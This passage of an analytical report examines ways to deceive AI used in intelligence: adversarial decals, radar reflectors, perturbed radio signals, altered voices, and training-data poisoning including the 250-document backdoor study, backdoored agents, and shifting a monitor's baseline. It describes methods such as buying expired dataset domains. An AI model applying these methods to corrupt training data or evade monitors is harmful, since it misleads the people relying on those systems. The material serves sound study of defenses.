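Shrestha and colleagues did most of their testing in a simulated city, where they knew the exact position of the camera. They placed two-meter decals with a computed pattern on vehicles and tested 2,534 views of three vehicles that they had not used to compute it. They also tested an ordinary decal of the same size on the same vehicles. Four detectors missed between 3 and 7 percent of the vehicles that carried a computed decal, but most of those misses also occurred with the ordinary one. After subtracting the ordinary decal's effect, the computed pattern added at most 2.6 percentage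 points to the miss rate.

Models that label every pixel were easier to fool than models that draw boxes, but their vulnerability varied widely. The computed decal raised the failure rate of the most vulnerable one by 60 percentage points and that of another by less than 2. With the camera almost directly overhead, the decal fooled one of these models 69 percent of the time from heights of 19 to 30 meters, but 3.6 percent of the time from 50 to 63 meters. The decal never worked when the camera's view was more than 60 degrees off vertical.

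A physical test used two die-cast model vehicles, photographed with and without small printed decals from distances scaled to match real heights. In all 21 pairs of photographs within the simulated height range, the detector found the vehicle both with and without the decal. A decal fooled the detector only once, in a closer photograph outside that range.

The decal may sometimes work, even though it failed in all 21 attempts. Shrestha and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/21), or 13.3 percent, which is the success rate at which 21 straight failures would happen only 5 percent of the time. The failures are therefore consistent with the 12.1 percent success rate they had found in simulation. The true bound is probably higher, because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. Counting each position once gives 1 − 0.05^(1/7), or about 35 percent. Shrestha and colleagues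 warn against applying their bound to full-size vehicles outdoors, and tests on two toy cars do provide little evidence about real ones.

### RAND's verdict after the newer trials

For moving vehicles, the 2026 work supports RAND more than it contradicts it. The detectors barely reacted to the printable decals, and the pattern became less effective with height even in simulation, where ink, lighting and placement caused no problems. Repeating a digital success in a physical test still looks difficult, and neither paper reports doing so from a height at which a surveillance aircraft would normally fly.

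This conclusion is less certain for large fixed targets. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that a very big pattern might suit a stationary or semipermanent target, and their point about repeated video frames doesn't apply to a collector who relies on occasional satellite photographs. None of these trials tested that case.

It is also the case closest to the concerns of Jingjie He, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Arms-control experts use satellite images to watch nuclear sites, which don't move. In her 2025 conference abstract, *An Expanding Counter-AI Matrix*, she warned that adding AI to this work could make it less accurate because the models are open to attack. She listed four dangers: poisoned training data, evasion, attempts to infer what data a model contains, and attempts to copy the model. Her May 2026 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *The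 emerging AI battlespace*, covers threats to the automated analysis of satellite images. It cites the trial by Du and colleagues but not RAND's.

The disagreement is narrower than it may seem, since Zhang and colleagues tested only evasion meant to hide things. Where the two overlap, the physical evidence supports He only by a long extrapolation, because a drone at 60 meters is hundreds of kilometers closer to a car than a satellite is. The two-meter decal in the simulated city was about 36 pixels wide at the resolution Shrestha and colleagues designed it for. In a satellite photograph with 30-centimeter pixels, it would be about 7 pixels wide, too few to show much of a pattern.

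### Why radar is different

Paint and ink do almost nothing to a radar image. Synthetic aperture radar makes pictures of the ground from the echoes of pulses it sends from a moving aircraft or satellite, so it works at night. Smooth metal with right angles returns strong echoes and appears bright. To change the image, a deceiver has to change the echoes, either with reflectors or with a transmitter that sends false ones.

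Zhang and colleagues used a computer simulation to test a cheap device, a corner reflector about a foot wide, made of three metal plates that meet at right angles. Its echo can be strong enough to obscure nearby objects. The team trained a detector on radar images of ten types of military vehicle set into larger landscapes, then added the calculated echo of a reflector to the center of each vehicle.

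Average precision fell from 57 percent to 32 percent. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene left it at 57 percent. After the team trained the detector on images that included the reflectors, its average precision on vehicles carrying them recovered to 56 percent.

The recovery shows that the image still held enough information for the detector to learn to work around the simulated reflector. It doesn't show how long a real collector would take to do the same. The team knew exactly what had changed and could produce as many training examples as it wanted, whereas a collector would first have to notice that vehicles were missing. The team didn't test larger reflectors, which it expected could cover a vehicle completely.

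Zhang and colleagues think reflectors are a poor way to hide in any case, because a cluster of bright points is conspicuous and simple software can find it without AI. A collector might respond by sending a camera, which is one reason that cross-checking with a second sensor matters. Transmitters could do more, since they can add false objects or noise anywhere in the image, but the deceiver must track the radar very accurately, and the result would mislead an analyst as well as a model. They therefore concluded that AI adds no practical weakness of its own to radar imagery. They excluded attacks on the digital image itself, which other researchers have used successfully against models that recognize vehicles in radar images.

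### Finding the pattern instead of the vehicle

A pattern that fools a vehicle detector tends to look unlike anything else on the ground, which can make the pattern itself easy to detect. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022), Adam Van Etten of In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investment firm that serves the CIA and other US agencies, computed 24 patterns to disguise cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone photographs. The patterns could fool a detector, but they were on average 24 percent more detectable than the vehicles they covered, and he questioned whether they counted as camouflage. Making a pattern more transparent, so that more of the vehicle showed through, made it less effective.

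Woo and Lee suggest similar defenses, such as searching vehicle surfaces for abnormal patterns and checking whether a detector's responses stay consistent from one video frame to the next. A deceiver could respond by making the pattern plainer. Shrestha and colleagues point out that some defenses look for sharp local changes in color, which their printable decals mostly lack, so such a defense might miss them. They didn't test this, and their restrictions also made the decals much weaker.

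An alert for the pattern sends an analyst an image that triage would have set aside, a benefit the collector does not get from repairing the vehicle detector. Zhang and colleagues add that a pattern is of little use to the deceiver once the collector has noticed it, because developers can train the model on that example.

A pattern detector would give analysts another stream of alerts to check. In the earlier example of a million images a day, analysts had time for 470 extra checks when the deceiver was hiding its launchers. The detector could fill that time with false alarms if it wrongly flagged even one image in 2,000, and the bright, irregular colors of roofs, playgrounds and market stalls could trigger such errors.

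## Radio signals, emitters and voices altered to mislead classifiers

Deceivers can alter a radio signal by tiny, exact amounts before it leaves the antenna, because their own equipment produces it. This gives them more control than they have over a pattern printed to fool a camera, which may not stay visible from the air. But the signal usually carries a message, so the alterations must leave it readable to the receiver on their own side.

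### What the models recognize

A radio sends data by changing a wave, and the scheme of changes is called modulation. The scheme can vary the wave's strength, frequency, phase (the position in its cycle) or a combination of these. A scheme with four phases carries two bits per change, while 256-QAM, which uses 256 combinations of strength and phase, carries eight.

Automatic modulation recognition identifies a signal's modulation scheme from the received wave alone. According to Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition*, operators used to do this by studying spectra and waveforms, which is too slow where signals change quickly. Huang and colleagues list signals intelligence and electronic warfare among the uses of automatic recognition. A collector generally needs to know the scheme before it can turn a signal back into bits, and the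 scheme can help identify the type of radio or radar that sent it.

Other models recognize individual transmitters. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* that small manufacturing deviations in oscillators, mixers and amplifiers distort the wave slightly without disturbing communication. A model trained on labeled recordings can learn each device's distortion, called its radio fingerprint. The fingerprint stays the same when the call sign changes, and a collector can use it without decrypting the message. Yuan and Sahay (2025) write in *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* that an eavesdropper with enough fingerprints could compile a directory of a private network's devices and infer which belong together.

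A wrong answer from either kind of model can help a deceiver. A signal with the wrong modulation label may go to a decoder that produces nonsense, and a headquarters radio with the wrong fingerprint may pass for an unimportant one.

### Keeping the message readable

The deceiver's problem can be written as

maximize over d: E[ L( f( He(x + d) + n ), y ) ]

subject to: ‖d‖² ≤ P and R( Hr(x + d) + n ) = m

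Here x is the original signal, stored as a list of samples, and d is the change the deceiver adds to it. The eavesdropper's model is f, the correct label is y, and L measures the model's error. He and Hr describe what the air does to the signal on its way to the eavesdropper and to the intended receiver, respectively. The noise is n, and E is the average over different conditions. The first constraint limits the energy of the change, ‖d‖², to at most P. The second requires the intended receiver's processing, R, to recover the message m.

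*Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues, 2025) gives the basic form of this problem, which limits the size of the change but has no intended receiver. Yuan and Sahay include the receiver, looking for the weakest change that makes the classifier err while requiring the receiver to identify the transmitter correctly after filtering the change out.

Engineers measure the strength of the change by the perturbation-to-signal ratio:

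PSR = 10·log10(power of the change / power of the signal)

PSR is measured in decibels (dB). At −20 dB, the change has 1 percent of the signal's power, and at −30 dB it has 0.1 percent. Adding the signal-to-noise ratio to the PSR gives the strength of the change relative to the noise. If the signal is 10 dB above the noise, a change at −20 dB is 10 dB below the noise, or a tenth of its power, so an eavesdropper would have trouble noticing it.

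The modulation determines how tight the second constraint is. At −20 dB, the change averages a tenth of the signal's amplitude. With four phases, a received symbol has to move by about 71 percent of the signal's amplitude before the receiver mistakes it for another, so the change does almost no harm. In 256-QAM the margin is about 8 percent, and the same change would cause many errors even without noise. Error correction could repair some of them, but a deceiver still has far less room to disguise a fast link than a slow one.

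Hiding a transmitter's fingerprint can avoid this conflict. Every WiFi transmission opens with a preamble, a fixed sequence that the receiver knows and uses to lock on to the signal. Yuan and Sahay consider an eavesdropper that identifies transmitters from the preamble, so they alter only the preamble and leave the data untouched. They argue that the receiver can still lock on as long as the change is weaker than the signal.

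### What the air does to a computed change

A deceiver computes d for a particular list of samples, but the eavesdropper never records exactly that list. Huang and colleagues' model of a received signal includes echoes, an unknown delay, a frequency difference between the two radios' oscillators, a phase rotation, and noise.

Timing matters because, as with pixels, small pushes in a computed change add up only when each follows the gradient. If the change arrives late, the pushes fall on the wrong samples and mostly cancel. For a classifier that takes 256 samples, each a pair of equally important numbers, the typical total is √512, or about 23, instead of 512, which is about 4 percent of the intended effect.

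Phase errors can weaken the change in a similar way when a second transmitter sends it. If its wave arrives 60 degrees away from the planned phase, only half the effect remains, because cos 60° = 0.5. At 90 degrees nothing remains, and beyond that the change pushes the classifier toward the correct answer. A transmitter that alters its own signal avoids much of this problem, because the signal and the change travel together. Its operator still can't correct for echoes on the way to an eavesdropper whose position is secret, because the path is unknown.

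Sadeghi and Larsson attacked modulation classifiers in 2018. According to Owfi and colleagues, their attacks succeeded both with full knowledge of the model and without it. The version without full knowledge, called a black-box attack, applied the same change to every signal. They found that change with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of examples varies most. A year later, Flowers, Buehrer and Headley distinguished changes made directly to a classifier's input from changes that have to travel by radio. They also counted the bit errors that an attack caused at the intended receiver. They concluded that modulation classifiers were vulnerable even to attacks sent by radio, but that effects in the receiver could weaken such attacks considerably.

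### Disguising a transmitter

Ma and colleagues recorded ten small radios that use LoRa, a low-power standard for connected devices, with the receiver two meters away in an office. A neural network trained to tell the radios apart was right 97.6 percent of the time. With full knowledge of the network, the researchers computed a separate −30 dB change for each transmission, which cut accuracy to 5.2 percent. Ordinary noise of the same power had almost no effect.

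Making one radio pass for another took much more power than hiding which radio was transmitting. With the change at −30 dB relative to the signal, the network labeled only 21.3 percent of transmissions as coming from the radio the researchers had chosen. That share rose to 71.6 percent at −25 dB and 98.9 percent at −5 dB, where the change has about a third of the signal's power.

Computing a separate change for every transmission is impractical because the attacker would have to know each transmission before it was sent. Ma and colleagues therefore also computed a single change that could be added to any transmission. Its success rate levels off at about 90 percent because a strong enough change makes the network attribute every transmission to one of the ten radios, and that radio did send a tenth of them. This would hide the other nine radios, but a collector would probably notice that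 one radio appeared to be sending all the traffic.

In their most realistic test, the attackers computed the single change using recordings made months earlier, with different radios and a different type of network from the victim's. They also assumed that a second transmitter would send the change after first detecting the victim's transmission. A LoRa preamble is eight identical sweeps of about a millisecond each. The attacker needs two sweeps to lock on and may lose up to another millisecond, which leaves 63 to 75 percent of the preamble to alter. With the change at 1.6 percent of the signal's power (−18 dB), the victim's network mislabeled 81.7 percent of transmissions (the paper's conclusion gives 80.5 percent).

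Only the original signals traveled by radio in these experiments. Ma and colleagues made every change in software, altering the processed picture of the signal that the network takes as input, and they describe this as the worst case. The success rate accounts for lost time and unfamiliar equipment, but it applies to a real attack only if a second transmitter can produce exactly that change in the picture. Echoes and phase errors could make this much harder.

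In Yuan and Sahay's study, the transmitter alters its own signal to fool an eavesdropper that is trying to tell whether the signal came from a trusted device. The study used recordings of 30 WiFi devices, five of them trusted, with four days of signals for training and a fifth day for testing. Both the alteration and the eavesdropper were simulated. The transmitter computed the alteration against the intended receiver's model and relied on it carrying over to the eavesdropper's model. The eavesdropper was right about 88 percent of the time on unaltered signals. When it took no precautions, altered signals cut its accuracy to about 30 percent if the alteration was computed in one step and 20 percent if it was computed in many.

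With only two possible answers, guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so those figures are less of a success for the transmitter than they look. An eavesdropper who learned that the classifier was right 20 percent of the time could reverse every answer and be right 80 percent of the time. A deceiver would do better to aim for 50 percent, where the answers contain no information.

Yuan and Sahay focus on an eavesdropper that expects altered signals. It cuts the signal into short overlapping stretches, measures the strength of each frequency in each one, and classifies the result. In their tests, the computed changes fell mostly in the highest or lowest frequencies, while the classifier relied mainly on the middle ones. The eavesdropper's accuracy stayed at about 80 percent when its network differed in design from the receiver's. When the designs matched, the changes transferred better,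 and accuracy fell to about 60 percent under the many-step attack.

A supporting proof shows that the change has little effect on the middle frequencies, but it assumes that the change stays out of them. When the transmitter had full knowledge of the eavesdropper's method, it computed a change aimed at exactly the measurements that method uses, and the classifier's accuracy fell steeply as the change grew stronger. How well the deception works therefore depends on how much the transmitter knows about the eavesdropper's classifier.

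The simulated eavesdropper was right next to the receiver, which Yuan and Sahay consider the position where the change harms the eavesdropper most. They suggest that transmitters combine computed changes with older protections such as directional antennas and frequency hopping, which reduce the quality of the signal an eavesdropper receives.

### Defending a modulation classifier

The usual defense is adversarial training, in which developers add altered examples with correct labels to the training data. Owfi and colleagues note that a model trained against one type of attack often remains vulnerable to others, and that accuracy also drops when radio conditions differ from those in training. They propose training on several attacks and then adapting the model to local conditions with a few labeled signals. This suits a network whose own radios send known test signals, but a collector listening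 to a foreign transmitter would first need an analyst to label some of its signals.

*A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that can be trained without adversarial examples. A network learns to predict clean signals from versions mixed with random noise. It then denoises every incoming signal before it reaches the classifier, which chooses among 24 modulation types. Training the denoiser took 1.2 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 14.7 hours for adversarial training.

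A setting between 0 and 1 specifies how clean the denoiser should assume the signal is, so a lower setting makes it remove more. The table gives the percentage of signals that the classifier labeled correctly at four settings. The two attacks are a many-step gradient method and Carlini and Wagner's method, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Both are the strongest versions that Liu and colleagues tested.

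| Denoiser setting | Unaltered signals | Many-step gradient attack | Carlini-Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 37.7 | 36.7 | 36.3 |
| 0.80 | 53.5 | 38.6 | 46.7 |
| 0.85 | 70.0 | 37.1 | 61.3 |
| 0.90 | 80.4 | 34.1 | 70.7 |

Liu and colleagues chose 0.85 for their comparison with adversarial training, which had an accuracy of about 64 percent on unaltered signals and 32 percent under the same Carlini-Wagner attack. The denoiser did better in both cases, but the classifier still mislabeled more than 60 percent of signals under the gradient attack.

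Strengthening the denoising by lowering the setting from 0.90 to 0.80 gains 4.5 points against the gradient attack but loses about 27 points on unaltered signals. If every error matters equally, that is worthwhile only when more than 85 percent of incoming signals carry the attack. A collector might accept the trade-off at a lower percentage for one important target, but probably not for a whole region's traffic.

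These tests took place entirely in software, and Liu and colleagues report no attack aimed at the denoiser and the classifier together. The attacks they did run may have ignored the denoiser, because at settings of 0.85 and above, accuracy was higher at every attack strength under AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks that should be hard to withstand, than under the gradient method alone. Yuan and Sahay's eavesdropper lost its advantage once the transmitter accounted for its method, and a denoiser may well have the same weakness.

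### RAND's voice test

Once a collector has decoded a call, a model may try to identify the speaker. Zhang and colleagues, who drove the patterned Jeep, tested how easily someone could prevent this while keeping the words clear to the person on the other end. They used a public speaker-identification model and recordings of 100 speakers in Mandarin, which they chose because speech models tend to do worse in it than in English.

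One of their four alterations was an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which adds computed, barely audible noise to a recording. The other three were crude alterations that added ordinary static, lowered the volume, or reduced the sampling rate (the number of sound measurements per second).

| Recording | Average identification accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 82 percent |
| Lower volume | 75 percent |
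| Computed noise | 70 percent |
| Static | 56 percent |
| Lower sampling rate | 32 percent |

The most effective method, reducing the sampling rate, was also one of the easiest. Zhang and colleagues report that a 10 percent reduction was enough to degrade identification significantly, although people couldn't hear the difference. The amount of static that can be added is limited, because too much also drowns out the words for the intended listener.

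A low sampling rate is easy to counter. The collector can convert every recording to the lowest rate in use before analyzing it, or train the model on recordings at many rates. Static is harder to counter because it covers part of the voice.

Crude alterations are also easier to detect. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the recordings by their main acoustic differences, the three crude versions separated clearly from the originals, while the computed one was much harder to pick out. But they acknowledge that static and weak signals also occur naturally, so a detector that flagged every poor recording would flag many unaltered ones. A deceiver might want a recording to be labelled "poor quality" if the collector's filters drop such recordings before anyone listens to them.

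The test is good evidence that crude methods can be enough, but it does little to show that they work better than computed ones. Carlini and Wagner designed their attack to mislead speech-to-text models, and Zhang and colleagues applied it to a speaker-identification model, so the 12-point drop is a side effect of an attack on a different task. Against speech-to-text, the attack worked almost perfectly when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. In one example, a person still heard "we plan on retreating" while the software wrote "continue forward", an error that could carry through every later step of a pipeline. Computing the noise took about a minute for each second of speech.

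The computed noise did not survive radio transmission. When Zhang and colleagues sent recordings through a small software-controlled radio, there was too much static to transcribe either the altered recordings or the originals. This result reflects a weakness in the transcription model as much as in the attack, since a deceiver hardly needs computed noise to defeat software that fails on an ordinary noisy link.

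Zhang and colleagues noted that computed attacks were improving, citing FAKEBOB, a 2021 method of attacking speaker recognition using only the model's answers to queries. It succeeded 34 to 68 percent of the time when transferred to other models and data, and 70 to 100 percent of the time when a loudspeaker played the altered voice to a microphone. Such tests typically put the loudspeaker beside the microphone in a quiet room, whereas a collector's recording may have passed through a telephone, a network and a radio link.

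## Poisoning models through the data they are trained on

Altering a signal or a voice deceives a finished model, whereas poisoning corrupts a model during training. Intelligence models are especially exposed to poisoning because the people they are meant to watch supply much of the training material. Patients who provide X-rays to train a hospital's model want a correct diagnosis, but a collector that trains a model to recognize a foreign navy's radars has to use pulses that the navy chose to transmit, often when it knew someone was listening. Pictures of a country's launchers come from parades and exercises, and samples of its official language come from broadcasts and websites that its government controls.

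A deceiver can therefore corrupt a model just by choosing what to display. If an army keeps a canvas frame on every launcher it parks in the open for two years, a detector trained on pictures of them may learn the frame as part of the launcher, then miss launchers used in wartime without it. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, describes a similar idea from West Point's Modern War Institute, in which an enemy manipulates how its vehicles look in training images.

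Collectors also rely on material that others have gathered. According to *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organization TNO, developing military detectors without open datasets or pretrained models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. The commercial language models on GenAI.mil learned from public text. Anyone can add to such text, including the pro-Russian Pravda network of websites, which tries to influence chatbots.

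### Degradation, targeted errors and backdoors

Poisoning can make a model worse at everything, wrong about one chosen thing, or wrong only when a trigger appears.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general degradation in language models. They corrupted a share ε of the training text and recorded each model's perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting the next word. On clean text, the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, roughly followed

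Δ ≈ C·ε^a

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. In a simple smooth theory, a would be 2. Training leaves the clean model at the bottom of a valley, where a small shift costs almost nothing, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues suggest that this happens because rare examples carry much of the information in language, and a training process that gives those examples more influence also gives the poison more. Both C and a rose with model size, so damage grew faster in larger models as the poisoned share increased.

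Poisoning that makes a model worse overall is probably the least useful kind for a deceiver. It takes a lot of data, and developers see the drop in performance when they test the model on clean examples.

A targeted error is much harder to notice. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent, of their own copy of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned pictures. The model they trained on it put a chosen picture in the wrong category 60 percent of the time. In another test, also with 1,000 images, they made a filter for indecent pictures reject a chosen image more than 90 percent of the time. If a collector's software discards pictures that such a filter rejects, an error like this would keep the image from reaching an analyst.

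*Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, classifies a backdoor as a targeted error that occurs only under a certain condition. Liezenga and colleagues built one into a detector of military vehicles by adding a conspicuous patch to some of its training images. In principle, a deceiver could later attach the same patch to a real tank. The backdoor worked only after they had poisoned a substantial part of the data, which made them doubt its practical value. They also had only a small set of vehicle pictures. A printed patch would have the same problem RAND found with its Jeep, because the camera has to be close enough to resolve the patch.

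### Datasets gathered from the web

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. Carlini and colleagues investigated whether an outsider could do so. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains that anyone can buy. The researchers calculated that a buyer could have controlled 0.01 percent of the images in LAION-400M for $60.

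To find out whether people still downloaded image datasets distributed as lists of links, researchers bought several of the domains linked in each of ten datasets, served no images, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Wikipedia could be poisoned in a different way because it publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a false edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently.

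They also looked for signs that someone had already bought domains for this purpose. In one collection, only one domain had changed both its owner and its pictures, and the new owner was serving advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M either, but they examined only a few thousand of the roughly 4 million domains with altered images, so they could have missed a small, careful operation.

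### The 250-document study

Earlier work on language models usually measured poisoning as a percentage of the training data. That made large models look safe, because even 0.1 percent of their data is a great deal of text. In October 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities challenged this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of four sizes from scratch, using 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text for each parameter (learned number).

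They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each contained ordinary writing, followed by the trigger `<SUDO>` and then gibberish. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the poison was a much smaller share of the larger models' data.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
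|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035 percent |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011 percent |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003 percent |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016 percent |

The result held up well within the study. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, repeating every setup three times and training the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They also resumed training an existing model, using a backdoor that switched its language from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text.

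The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. Commercial models go through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the study did not test whether the backdoor would survive it. The study also did not include models above 13 billion parameters or more complicated hidden behavior. Anthropic itself calls both open questions, so ExecutiveGov goes too far when it says that 250 documents can compromise a model "of any size". Gibberish would also be a poor way to deceive an analyst, who would notice a summary that turned into random words.

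A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor for a harder behavior would survive post-training. They poisoned 0.1 percent of a 100-billion-token training set so that a trigger would make a model issue a computer command of the attacker's choice. They then used ordinary, clean post-training to turn the models into agents that type computer commands. When the trigger was one that occurs naturally in users' requests, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of prompts, and the smallest agent, with 0.6 billion parameters, did so on 13.1 percent. When the trigger was an unusual string planted in a document, even the largest agent did so on only 10.5 percent.

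In the one training run at the lowest dose, 2,500 documents, the planted string worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250-document study. About the same amount of poisoned text reliably produced gibberish in that study, but had almost no effect here, where the behavior was harder and the model went through post-training. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and text, but it gives good reason not to assume that 250 documents are enough for other attacks.

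The natural trigger matters more to a collector because a foreign unit's name would appear in intercepted messages without the deceiver planting it. But neither study tested a behavior as subtle as leaving that unit out of a summary. Hu and colleagues' backdoor always produced the same command, and they say it is unknown whether a more flexible behavior would last as well.

Clean training data can also affect how well poisoning works, which a count of poisoned documents leaves out. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, put a white patch in the corner of 500 pictures of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, labeled them all "7", and trained a small classifier on them together with correctly labeled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added the patch to new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the classifier labeled them 7 9.8 percent of the time. When they also added 9,000 clean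 pictures of 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5 percent.

The clean pictures strengthened the backdoor by making the classifier rely on the patch. At first, every 0 to 4 in the data had both a patch and the label "7", so the classifier could learn that those shapes were 7s and ignore the patch. Once the data also included the same shapes without a patch and with correct labels, only the patch distinguished the pictures with false labels. Clarke and colleagues saw similar effects when they fine-tuned language models, which means training finished models further on a smaller set of examples.

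### Raising a monitor's expected count

Some models keep learning after the collector deploys them, and a deceiver can mislead them with genuine activity. Simpson's idea of gradually increasing transport flights depends on this.

Suppose a monitor starts with an expected count of 100 vehicles at a base and raises an alert when the actual count is at least 30 higher. Each week, after making this check, it moves the expected count a fifth of the way toward the new one. If 100 more vehicles arrived in one week, it would raise an alert immediately. The deceiver adds five a week instead. If g is this week's gap between the actual and expected counts, then

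next week's gap = 0.8·g + 5

because the update removes a fifth of the gap and five more vehicles arrive. The gap starts at 5 and rises toward 25, where the two effects cancel.

| Week | Vehicles | Expected count | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 100 | 5 |
| 5 | 125 | 108.2 | 16.8 |
| 10 | 150 | 127.7 | 22.3 |
| 20 | 200 | 175.3 | 24.7 |

The base doubles in 20 weeks without an alert. The fastest steady increase that stays hidden is the alert margin multiplied by the update rate, or 30 × 0.2 = 6 vehicles a week. A deceiver who doesn't know these settings can add vehicles more slowly to be safe. At two vehicles a week the gap stays below 10, but doubling the base takes 50 weeks.

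A collector could make the monitor update its expected count more slowly. If the expected count moved only a tenth of the way toward the observed count each week, the monitor would raise an alert in week 9, at 145 vehicles. If the expected count stayed fixed at 100, the alert would come in week 6. Either change would also produce more alerts about ordinary growth and seasonal exercises, which updating the expected count is meant to prevent.

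Researchers have measured a similar attack in software security. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes Lily, a tool that looks for hidden malicious functions in software updates by comparing a program's behavior with a record of what is normal. When the researchers put 100 malicious samples into that record, Lily's detection rate fell by almost half, to 54 percent for individual code changes and 46 percent for full releases. A hardened version removed all the samples and recovered the lost performance. True vehicle counts that rise slowly would probably be harder to remove, because no single count looks wrong.

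### Wrong labels that return as training data

A collector can also spread a deception when it retrains its own models. Labeling images by hand is slow, so developers may reuse labels that an earlier model produced, including any it got wrong because it was deceived.

Suppose a deceiver disguises a launcher, and a classifier labels 700 of 1,000 photographs of it "truck" and the other 300 "launcher". Analysts confirm the 300 launcher alerts but never check the 700 photographs labeled "truck". Developers then train the next version on all 1,000 photographs with these labels. If that version can't distinguish the 700 from the 300, its best fit to the labels is a launcher score of about 0.3 for every photograph. With a threshold of 0.5, it labels them all "truck". The disguise's success rate rises from 70 to 100 percent without any further action by the deceiver.

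Retraining can also defeat a disguise, because reusing labels reinforces whichever answer the old model gave more often. If the original classifier had been wrong about only 400 of the photographs, the new score would be about 0.6, and the new version would recognize every launcher. Analysts could prevent the harm by correcting just over 200 of the 700 false truck labels, but they would have to find them among pictures of real trucks.

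Reading the data may not reveal poisoning when one language model learns from another's output. Clarke and colleagues told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. None of the lists contained a German word. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists and on 100,000 others written without the German instruction. The copy answered in German 72 percent of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

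Earlier research found that this kind of hidden transfer requires both models to start from the same base model. A collector that fine-tunes a new summarizer on an old one's summaries could easily meet that condition.

### What the deceiver cannot know

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data. An outside deceiver has to rely on the collector to gather the material, keep it, label it as the deceiver hopes, and use the resulting model. If a web crawler picked up a quarter of the planted pages and filters kept a fifth of those, the deceiver would need to publish 5,000 pages to get 250 into training. A state could easily do that, but it couldn't tell whether the real fractions were a quarter and a fifth or a hundred times smaller.

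In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) developed HalfLife, a method for estimating how much planted text survives web crawling and data cleaning. They applied it to text that an attacker could post in websites' public discussion sections, and concluded that poisoning data this way is feasible. A deceiver could make similar estimates for public datasets, but not for a collector's classified ones. Anthropic likewise argues that access to the training data limits attackers more than the number of documents does, since an attacker sure of getting one page into the data could make that page longer.

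If an analyst recognizes the disguised launcher and labels it correctly, the planted material helps the collector instead. The deceiver also can't see the rest of the training set, and in Clarke and colleagues' experiments that data determined whether the same poison worked. Even if a backdoor works, the collector may have switched to another model by the time the deceiver needs it, as the Pentagon's recent changes of language-model supplier suggest.

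### Provenance records and filters

A provenance record shows where each training item came from, when the collector obtained it, and who has changed it since. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners recommended keeping such records in 2025, ExecutiveGov reports. For web collections, Carlini and colleagues proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of every file. A hash is a short code that changes if the file does. Six of the ten collections they had studied adopted the hash checks. Carlini and colleagues also suggested delaying Wikipedia snapshots or randomizing their order to give moderators time to remove false edits.

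Hash checks also reject harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures. About 175 million of LAION-400M's 408 million images had changed between its release and the first of Carlini and colleagues' later downloads. A strict check would have discarded more than 40 percent of the collection to guard against an attack that nobody had seen in use.

Provenance records offer little protection against what an adversary chooses to display. The record for the launcher with the canvas frame would correctly show that the collector's own satellite photographed it at a known base on a known date.

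Filters that look for suspicious content have to catch nearly all of it. If 250 documents are enough to plant a backdoor and 2,500 reach the filter, removing 90 percent of them still leaves a working backdoor. Hu and colleagues found that ordinary prose stating the hidden rule as a fact worked better than fake transcripts of the behavior. Such prose also gives a filter less to recognize. Testing a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone can also miss poison, because the poison Clarke and colleagues used had little or no effect until they added clean data.

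For images, Liezenga and colleagues trained a network to compress and rebuild slices of normal pictures. The network rebuilds unfamiliar patches badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy marks an image as suspect. The method outperformed the existing methods they tested, but they want larger military datasets before drawing firm conclusions. With intelligence data, filters that remove unusual items could also discard evidence of a new weapon.

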